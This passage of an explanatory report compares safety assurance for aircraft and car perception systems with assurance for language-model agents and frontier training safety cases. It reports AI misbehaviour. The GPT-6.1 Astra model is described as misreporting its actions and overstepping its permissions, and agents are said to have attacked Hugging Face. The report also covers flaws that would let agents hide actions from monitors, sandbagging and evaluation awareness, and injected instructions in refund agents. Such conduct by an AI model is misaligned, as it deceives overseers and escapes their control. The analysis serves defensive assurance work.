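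Splitting the claim into two rates does not reduce the testing either. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor leaves fewer than 1 in 100 of the network's misses unflagged, a developer needs 299 misses, all of them flagged. If the network misses 1 runway in 1,000, collecting 299 misses takes about 299,000 approaches. Directly showing that the combined rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about the same number, 299,572 approaches without an unflagged miss. The developer can collect misses faster in a simulator or in harder conditions, but must then show that they resemble the misses that occur in service.

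*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) measured a monitor in the right way, on the failures of the perception system it was monitoring. In 100 difficult scenarios, the system had 31 failures that it did not report. The monitor, which tracks objects over time, caught 29 of them. In one case, it detected that a nearby pedestrian had vanished from the system's output without leaving the area. But missing two of 31 failures shows only that the monitor misses fewer than about 19% of such failures, at 95% confidence. If it missed 19%, it would reduce a perception miss rate of 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 5,300.

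### False alarms

Lowering a monitor's alarm threshold catches more misses but interrupts more good approaches. Between 6 km and 500 m from the runway, the camera takes about 786 images. If the monitor raises a false alarm on 1 image in 1,000, and the alarms are independent, 54% of approaches will have at least one. To interrupt no more than 1 approach in 100, the monitor must raise a false alarm on no more than about 1 image in 78,000.

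The developer can require several alarms in a row before the system reacts. This removes isolated false alarms but delays the response. It helps less when false alarms come in runs, as they may when the sun shines into the lens for several seconds.

Even a monitor with a low false-alarm rate can be hard to trust. Suppose it catches 99% of misses and interrupts 1 good approach in 100. In a million approaches that include 1,000 misses, it gives 990 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones. About ten alarms in eleven would be false, and pilots might start to ignore them.

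In a car that responds automatically, as Ünal and colleagues note, an unnecessary fallback in dense traffic is itself a safety hazard.

### What follows an alarm

A fallback is what the system or a person does when the function can no longer continue. In a handover, the system prompts a person to take control. If no one responds, or the car has no driver, the automated driving system brings the car to a minimal risk condition, usually a stop in the safest place it can reach. Pilots can abandon a landing by climbing away, which is called a go-around.

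*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends giving each monitored condition a required response and a deadline, because an alarm that comes too late for safe action is useless. The times below are calculated for the earlier examples. The ten seconds for the driver, three for the pilots and five for the aircraft are assumptions that a developer would have to replace with measurements.

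| Response | Steps | Time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handover at 100 km/h | The driver looks up, understands the situation and takes control | 10 s | 278 m |
| Stop from 100 km/h | The car brakes at 4 m/s² | 7 s | 96 m |
| Emergency stop from 50 km/h | The car reacts in 0.3 s and brakes at 6 m/s² | 2.6 s | 20 m |
| Go-around at 70 m/s | The pilots react in 3 s, and the aircraft stops descending 5 s later | 8 s | 560 m |

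If the car meets a fog bank outside its ODD, it may need the first two steps in sequence. It would ask the driver to take over, wait ten seconds without an answer, and then brake to a stop, covering 374 m in all. The ODD monitor must detect the fog from at least that far away for the car to stop before reaching it. If the monitor detects the fog only once the car is inside, part of the fallback takes place outside the ODD, and the developer has to show that the car can still stop safely there.

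The car has only one second to recognise the woman in the dark coat. If the network misses her, a monitor has to catch the error and start braking within that second. Handing control to the driver would take too long, as would waiting for several seconds of consistent evidence.

In the runway camera example, visibility drops 36 seconds before the aircraft reaches the runway, which leaves more time to respond. If the monitor takes five seconds to confirm the change, the pilots can still complete the eight-second transition to a climb with 23 seconds to spare. The aircraft would lose about 20 m of height before it stopped descending. If the pilots can see the runway, it may be enough to remove the marking and let them continue.

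### Run-time assurance

In run-time assurance, developers surround a function they cannot fully certify with simpler parts they can certify. ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) describes the method, mainly for uncrewed aircraft. The certified parts are an input manager that checks incoming data, a safety monitor, a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe, and a switch that selects which function is in control.

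ASTM uses two limits. The outer limit marks the edge of safe operation, and if the aircraft crosses it, the run-time assurance has failed. The inner limit triggers the recovery function early enough to keep the aircraft from reaching the outer one. Developers must account for every delay from the sensor's measurement to the end of the recovery. They should also specify an acceptable false-alarm rate and prevent rapid switching between the normal and recovery functions.

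The protection covers only situations that the monitor can detect and the recovery function can handle:

covered domain = (situations some monitor can detect) ∩ (situations some recovery function can handle)

ASTM's main example is a system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. The US Air Force uses a version of it on F-16 fighters. In this example, the pilot is the uncertified function. The system compares the aircraft's path with the terrain, takes control when a crash is imminent, and returns control once the aircraft is clear. It works without determining why the pilot failed to pull up.

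An uncrewed aircraft that steers by a runway camera could use a similar design. The monitor would compare the aircraft's satellite position with a safe corridor to the runway, and the recovery function would fly a go-around if the aircraft left the corridor. This would limit the effect of a wrong detection without checking the detection. But satellite positioning would have to be accurate enough to show whether the aircraft was in the corridor, and the aircraft would need the camera less as that accuracy approached what landing requires.

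Run-time assurance therefore works best for functions whose dangerous results conventional sensors can measure, such as flying too low, too fast or outside a permitted area. It is harder to apply to pedestrian detection, because no map contains the positions of pedestrians. Dario and colleagues observe that complex vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to neural networks. A second network could be the monitor, but ASTM requires the monitor to meet the assurance level set by the safety assessment, so the developer would have to certify that network instead. ASTM also warns designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a poorly designed function.

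### Safety nets

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* proposes a stronger guarantee for a narrower class of functions. A safety net is a table of the inputs a network is known to get wrong, with the correct answers. The system looks up each input in the table before using the network, and if the input is there, it uses the stored answer.

The researchers applied this to two simplified collision-avoidance systems. Each began as a table of the correct advice for every combination of inputs on a grid, such as the distance and direction of another aircraft. They trained small networks to reproduce the table, compared the networks' answers with it at every grid point and stored the errors. The networks were right at 99.65% of the points in the horizontal system and 97.77% in the vertical one. With their safety nets, the two systems used about 5 and 223 MiB of memory, whereas a table-only version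 of the full collision-avoidance system needs at least 4 GiB.

The combined system agrees with the original table at every grid point, no matter how poor the network is. A worse network only requires a larger safety net. The researchers argue that this meets EASA's objective on generalisation bounds, because they checked every point on the grid instead of estimating performance from a sample.

The guarantee holds only at the grid points. In service, the system rounds each input to the nearest point, so a developer must still show that the grid is fine enough. The original table must also be correct, because the safety net reproduces any mistake in it.

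The method compresses a function whose correct answers developers already have. It could suit other systems with a few numerical inputs and a complete table of answers, but not the runway camera. Even for a 10-by-10-pixel greyscale image with 256 brightness levels, there are about 10²⁴¹ possible images, and nobody has a table of the runway's position in each.

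## Applying the approach to general AI systems

Aircraft and car makers write an operational design domain (ODD) for one function at a time. A language model has no single function, since it can draft a contract, write software or plan a holiday. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), written for the security firm Trail of Bits, Heidy Khlaaf argued that a general model has too many applications for anyone to assess its risks as a whole. Khlaaf proposed that assessors instead define an ODD and carry out a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

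Khlaaf compares evaluating AI models to approving aircraft designs. An aviation authority approves a particular design against particular requirements and has no procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle. She considers it equally unproductive to insist on evaluating a model for every conceivable task before assessing it for any one of them.

Khlaaf's ODD has five categories: the application (with 17 examples, from law to human health), the people involved, the part of the system through which harm could arise, protected characteristics such as age and disability, and assets such as data and money. Assessors go through the categories looking for hazards, then rank each by severity and probability.

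Khlaaf's framework is closer to a checklist for finding hazards than to the ODDs of cars and aircraft. "Law" is a subject, not a measurable limit like visibility of 1 to 3 km, so a program could not reliably check whether a conversation is inside it. Protected characteristics and assets mostly describe who or what could suffer harm, not the conditions in which the system works. Khlaaf encourages developers to add finer categories, but estimating probabilities is outside her paper's scope. The framework therefore helps developers decide what to test but does not show how to obtain a failure rate for each condition.

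### Later proposals for agents

An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a payment system, that it can operate by itself. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives agents a stricter ODD than Khlaaf's. If W is the set of possible states of the world, the ODD is a certified subset of it, W_ODD. A monitor estimates the current state, ŵ, and calculates the risk of being outside:

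R = P(ŵ ∉ W_ODD)

A gate then returns a fixed yes or no. If the agent acts outside the ODD, every guarantee that depends on the ODD lapses. The ODD also covers what the agent is permitted to do. In the paper's example, a robot may be able to cross a crowded hospital corridor but be barred from it at certain hours.

Permission matters for software agents too, since many of them could open a personnel file they aren't authorized to read. The guarantee is only as reliable as the estimate ŵ, which is harder to obtain for these agents. Checking whether the corridor is open takes only a clock, but it is much harder to determine whether an email comes from the person named in it.

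*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a review of agents that help run computer networks, places more weight on the controls around the model, such as tools that accept only inputs of a specified form, explicit budgets, independent checks before an action, and a way to reverse it. The review cautions that its equations provide terms for comparing agents but are not evidence that any deployment meets a limit. *Assured Autonomy* (2025) argues more generally that systems with more autonomy should have more explicit constraints.

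*Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (Ryan and McDermid, 2024) points to a weakness in all of these proposals. People define an operating domain from their own understanding of how conditions vary and what a system's limits are. For a camera, engineers know enough optics to explain why fog lowers contrast and to measure how much, but they have no comparable theory of which changes in wording will alter a language model's answer.

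### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes a similar idea law for uses it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. It bases its requirements on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions stated in the instructions and sales material.

| Article | What the provider must do | Example for a system that screens applicants |
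|---|---|---|
| 9 | Assess the risks in intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set beforehand | Consider what happens if recruiters reject everyone below a certain score without reading the applications |
| 13 | Give users instructions that state the purpose, the expected accuracy and circumstances that could affect it | State that accuracy is lower for applications translated from another language |
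| 15 | Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, and declare the accuracy | Show that hidden text in an application does not raise its score |

The Act sets no minimum accuracy, so the provider has to justify the threshold, as a car maker does under UN R185. For most of the listed uses, including recruitment, the provider also assesses its own compliance. Stettinger's *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High Risk AI Based Systems* brings the ODD into the assessment of high-risk systems under the Act. The ODD suits this assessment because an accuracy figure means little without the conditions in which it holds.

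The Act largely leaves aircraft and road vehicles to their own laws. Articles 9, 13 and 15 don't apply to them directly, but the European Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes new aviation and vehicle rules. That is why EASA's 2025 proposal responds to the Act.

The duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force. The Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in the Act, including recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU product-safety laws.

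A general assistant has no such narrow purpose. If a company turns one into a tool for screening applicants, that company can legally become the provider and take on the high-risk duties. The developer of the underlying model has separate duties, which are heavier for models that pose systemic risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how OpenAI assesses such models after releasing them and, in some cases, when it uses them only internally.

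### A refund agent and a general assistant

Suppose an online retailer uses a language-model agent to handle refunds. The agent deals with one customer's order at a time, in English. Its three tools let it look up the order, refund up to €50, and pass the conversation to staff. The model's developer also sells the model as an assistant with a browser, email, files and a command line. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) similarly separates domain-specific agents from general-purpose ones, and classes command-line agents such as Claude Code as general-purpose.

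The table compares the two products on five features that ODD-based assurance relies on.

| Feature | Refund agent | General assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A domain with limits | Three tools and one order at a time | Whatever the user asks and the computer allows |
| Conditions that developers can list | Type of request, order status, amount | No agreed list |
| Tests that resemble use | Past conversations with customers | A sample of tasks that the developer thought of |
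| A system that stays fixed | One version, kept until the retailer has tested the next | New versions, and websites and files that change |
| A fallback that does not depend on the model | A refund limit in ordinary code, and staff | Isolation and monitoring, partly by other models |

The most important part of the refund agent's domain is easy to enforce. Customers can write anything, but ordinary code will reject a refund of €60 whatever the model outputs. The agent's three tools also allow only 27 different sequences of three actions, while 50 tools would allow 125,000.

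The retailer could describe conversations by type of request (four bands), order status (four), amount (three), length (three) and whether the customer has pasted in text from elsewhere (none, ordinary text, or text containing instructions to the agent). That makes 432 cells. If each cell needs 299 trials without an error to support an error rate below 1 in 100, the retailer needs 129,168 trials in total. At 30 seconds per conversation, 100 copies of the agent could finish in about 11 hours, whereas aircraft would need years to collect as many approaches. The limiting factor is the supply of realistic conversations. If the developer produces 299 conversations by changing names in one template, they provide little more evidence than 299 video frames from a single approach.

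Unlike weather, hostile users can deliberately repeat an input that makes the system fail. Suppose a particular sentence makes the agent refund goods that nobody returned, and only one ordinary customer in a million would happen to write it. The tests will almost certainly miss it, and the measured error rate will be accurate until someone posts the sentence online. If 10,000 people then use it, the retailer could lose €500,000 in refunds of €50 each. The retailer also needs a daily limit on total refunds, because an average over past conversations cannot predict how often people will use a trick once they know about it.

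Errors also accumulate over long tasks. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious error at each step, and the errors are independent, a three-step refund goes wrong about 0.3% of the time and a 200-step task about 18% of the time. Short tests would badly underestimate the risk in the longer task. After a long-running model took unwanted actions inside the company, OpenAI similarly concluded that evaluations should match both the mix and the length of real tasks. Its engineers built new tests from the observed failures. They also added new safeguards and replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. OpenAI reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions and missed only low-severity ones. In the terms of ISO 21448, this reduces the known hazardous scenarios, but replaying old failures is much less useful for finding unknown ones.

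### New versions and independent fallbacks

Test results apply only to the version tested, because a new version can behave worse than the one before it. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release its model GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model had regressed from its predecessor in two areas: it was less honest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. A company that had certified an agent running on the earlier model could not have relied on the same evidence after switching to Astra.

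If the developer still supplies the old version, the retailer can keep using it until the tests have been repeated. Even then, the product can change if it stores notes from earlier conversations, because those notes change the model's inputs. A certifier would want a record of the prompt, the tools and any stored memory, along with the model's weights.

If the refund agent fails, ordinary code can pass the conversation to staff after ten messages or block any refund above the limit. Like run-time assurance in aircraft, this contains the damage without checking the model's judgment, so a wrong refund below the limit, such as €40, would still go through.

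The general assistant is harder to contain because its dangerous actions use the same tools as its useful ones. Developers can run it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and have other models monitor it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents showed why sandboxing alone is not enough. Monitors can also miss actions. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

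A runway camera may leave its ODD because of a rain shower, whereas an agent with a difficult task might search for a gap in the ODD monitor if the gap leads to a solution. The developer therefore cannot assume that the agent's failures and the monitor's failures are independent, and has to test the monitor against agents that are trying to get past it.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model can tell a test from real use. A perception network might also perform differently in tests and in service, because the images differ, but it has no goal that would give it a reason to behave well during a test. A language model can reason about why it has received a request, and its conclusion may affect what it does.

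Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, and OpenAI trained the models o3 and o4-mini to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking instructions or deliberately underperforming (*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, September 2025). Across 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

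The models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation might be a test. When the researchers varied this awareness, covert actions became less common when a model believed it was in a test and more common when it did not. The researchers therefore could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests.

A short calculation shows what this does to a measured rate. Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of the tests, misbehaves at rate *a* in those, and misbehaves at rate *u* in the rest. The measured rate is:

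m = ra + (1 − r)u

If the model never mistakes real use for a test, its rate of misbehaviour in service is *u*, not the measured rate *m*. If *m* is 0.4%, and the model recognises 90% of tests and never misbehaves in those, then *u* is 4%, ten times *m*. The 90% is invented, and the true share of tests recognised, *r*, is difficult to find because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

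When a model recognises some tests as tests, fewer of them count as evidence of how it behaves in use. A developer who runs 2,995 tests without a failure can normally claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If the model recognised nine in ten of those tests, only about 300 count, and they support a claim of about 1 in 100. Running ten times as many tests would support the original claim, but only if the developer knew what share the model had recognised. If the model recognises every test, running more of the same kind provides no evidence of how it behaves in use.

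Newer models have made the problem more pressing. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published later in September 2025, reported that in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit, the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with that suspicion, misaligned behaviour sometimes became more common. In February 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that Apollo saw so much awareness of being tested in preliminary testing that it gave no formal assessment. Apollo thought its tests would yield little evidence about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

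The best remedy is to test the agent in real use. A retailer could give the refund agent live messages and hold back its refunds until a person had checked them, much as an airline could run a runway camera with the display switched off. This works fairly well when a conversation takes three steps. Over 200 steps, simulated websites and colleagues have to respond convincingly to everything the agent does, and one implausible reply may show the agent that it is being tested. Restricting an agent to short tasks therefore also makes its test results more believable.

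### The case for and against restriction

All five features favour the refund agent, and there are good safety reasons for selling language models only in that form. The developer can state what the agent is for, test it under those conditions, and put limits on it that hold even if the model misbehaves. The second fault reported in GPT-6.1 Astra, using tools without permission, would matter less in an agent that had no other tools.

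But much of a language model's value comes from tasks that nobody listed in advance. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* finds these models useful in network operations because they can connect evidence, hypotheses and actions across scattered systems. An engineer tracing a fault may need logs from one system, a configuration file from another and an email from a supplier. If each agent can read only one of these, the engineer still has to connect them.

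The refund agent has the same limitation on a smaller scale. Suppose a parcel is lost because the courier has the wrong address. A general assistant could compare the records, write to the courier and arrange another delivery. The refund agent can only refund the customer or call for staff. If 15% of customers have problems like this, staff must deal with them all, and the retailer will want to give the agent more tools.

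Every extension needs new evidence. A fourth tool raises the number of three-step sequences from 27 to 64, and an email tool lets the agent affect people who are not the retailer's customers. The retailer could add tools one at a time and run new tests each time.

Khlaaf's rule of one assessment per application would be expensive for a product with thousands of uses, and small uses might never be assessed. People may also take those tasks to an unrestricted assistant instead. The rule makes most sense where mistakes are serious, hard to reverse or hard for the user to notice, as with payments, medical advice and changes to a live computer network. Developers could restrict the model's tools for those uses and leave it open for others. An ODD would add little when a person asks for help rewording an email, because they can read the result before sending it.

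Some risks also arise before there is a product to restrict. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation, and another agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. None of these agents was a product with customers and an intended purpose. An ODD for the refund agent would not have affected what the underlying model did before the retailer received it.

### Safety cases for frontier models

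Developers of the most capable ("frontier") models have borrowed another tool from safety-critical industries to deal with such risks, the safety case. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) notes that industries including nuclear, defence and automotive have used safety cases for six decades. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, tie a safety case to the context in which developers deploy the system. The ODD supplies that context for a runway camera, but the context for a general model is much less definite.

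The early proposals avoided this difficulty by arguing from what a model cannot do. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggested that developers could use tests for dangerous capabilities to show that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe. If a model could not help any user build a weapon, the developer would not need a list of conditions. The UK's AI Security Institute worked with outside researchers on a template for one such safety case, which covers cyberattacks. Under the template, assessors describe how an attack could cause harm, choose tasks that represent its difficult steps, and argue that a model that fails those tasks could not carry out the attack.

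This argument stops working once a model passes the tests, or could be failing them on purpose. The developer must then argue that safeguards will prevent harm or that the model will not use its abilities to cause it. Anthropic sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model whose developers cannot rule out either a catastrophic capability or deliberate underperformance in tests. *Safety Cases* (2024) proposed a procedure closer to aviation's, in which developers divide the system into parts, argue that each is unlikely to cause an unacceptable outcome, and then examine how the parts interact. They may attach a probability to each claim, but need not.

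On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it wanted structured safety documentation before any frontier model continued reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

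The guidelines cover how developers train, contain and monitor the model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block progress. Graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, since the model could otherwise learn to hide its intentions from a monitor that reads that reasoning. The guidelines apply only to this stage of training, not to deployment.

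*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes who decides whether an OpenAI training run can go ahead. A colleague outside the team that wrote the safety case looks for holes in it and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must reply. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. OpenAI must also be ready to pause every affected run if a new finding, such as a security flaw, invalidates the safety case. These rules are stricter than what many safety cases require after approval, though everyone with a veto works for the company.

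By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its own process. It also signed agreements with four outside assessors. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will examine:

- Training did not encourage the model to subvert its developers' controls.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
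- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Much of the argument depends on the last claim, because if a monitor misses half of all attempts, a clean record of internal use is poor evidence that no model has made one. The claim corresponds to the monitor's miss rate in the runway example, which a developer has to measure on the network's real failures. Here the real failures may be few, and the monitor's records don't include the ones it missed. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports, from which OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they will have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

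The table compares OpenAI's case for a training run with the case for a runway camera.

| | Runway camera | Frontier model in training |
|---|---|---|
| Context | An ODD with measured limits | A training run inside a sandbox |
| Main claim | The miss rate is below a limit in every cell | The model is unlikely to subvert its controls, and monitors would catch it |
| Tolerable failure | A rate derived from the severity of a miss | Risk that is "sufficiently minimized" |
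| Evidence | Labelled approaches, design records and tests of the onboard version | Reviews of training data, attempts to provoke misbehaviour, and monitoring records |
| Who decides | A public authority | The company's leaders |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes tolerable failure as risk that has been sufficiently minimised, and for models at its highest capability threshold it also requires safeguards during development. Two competent reviewers could disagree about whether a risk meets that standard, with no figure to settle the matter. Vehicle regulators have the same difficulty with "reasonable coverage", but a car maker can at least count pedestrians and kilometres, whereas OpenAI's developers would have to count a model's attempts at subversion, which the model may hide.

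OpenAI has since proposed a way to decide when a developer must produce such evidence. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set capability level. They would base the levels on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and on other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect the gains that models make by reasoning in steps.

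These capability levels would work somewhat like assurance levels, since both determine how much evidence a developer must provide. But an assurance level depends on the consequences of failure in a particular use. A model has the same perplexity whether it issues €40 refunds or controls a power station, so a capability threshold cannot replace the hazard assessment for either use.
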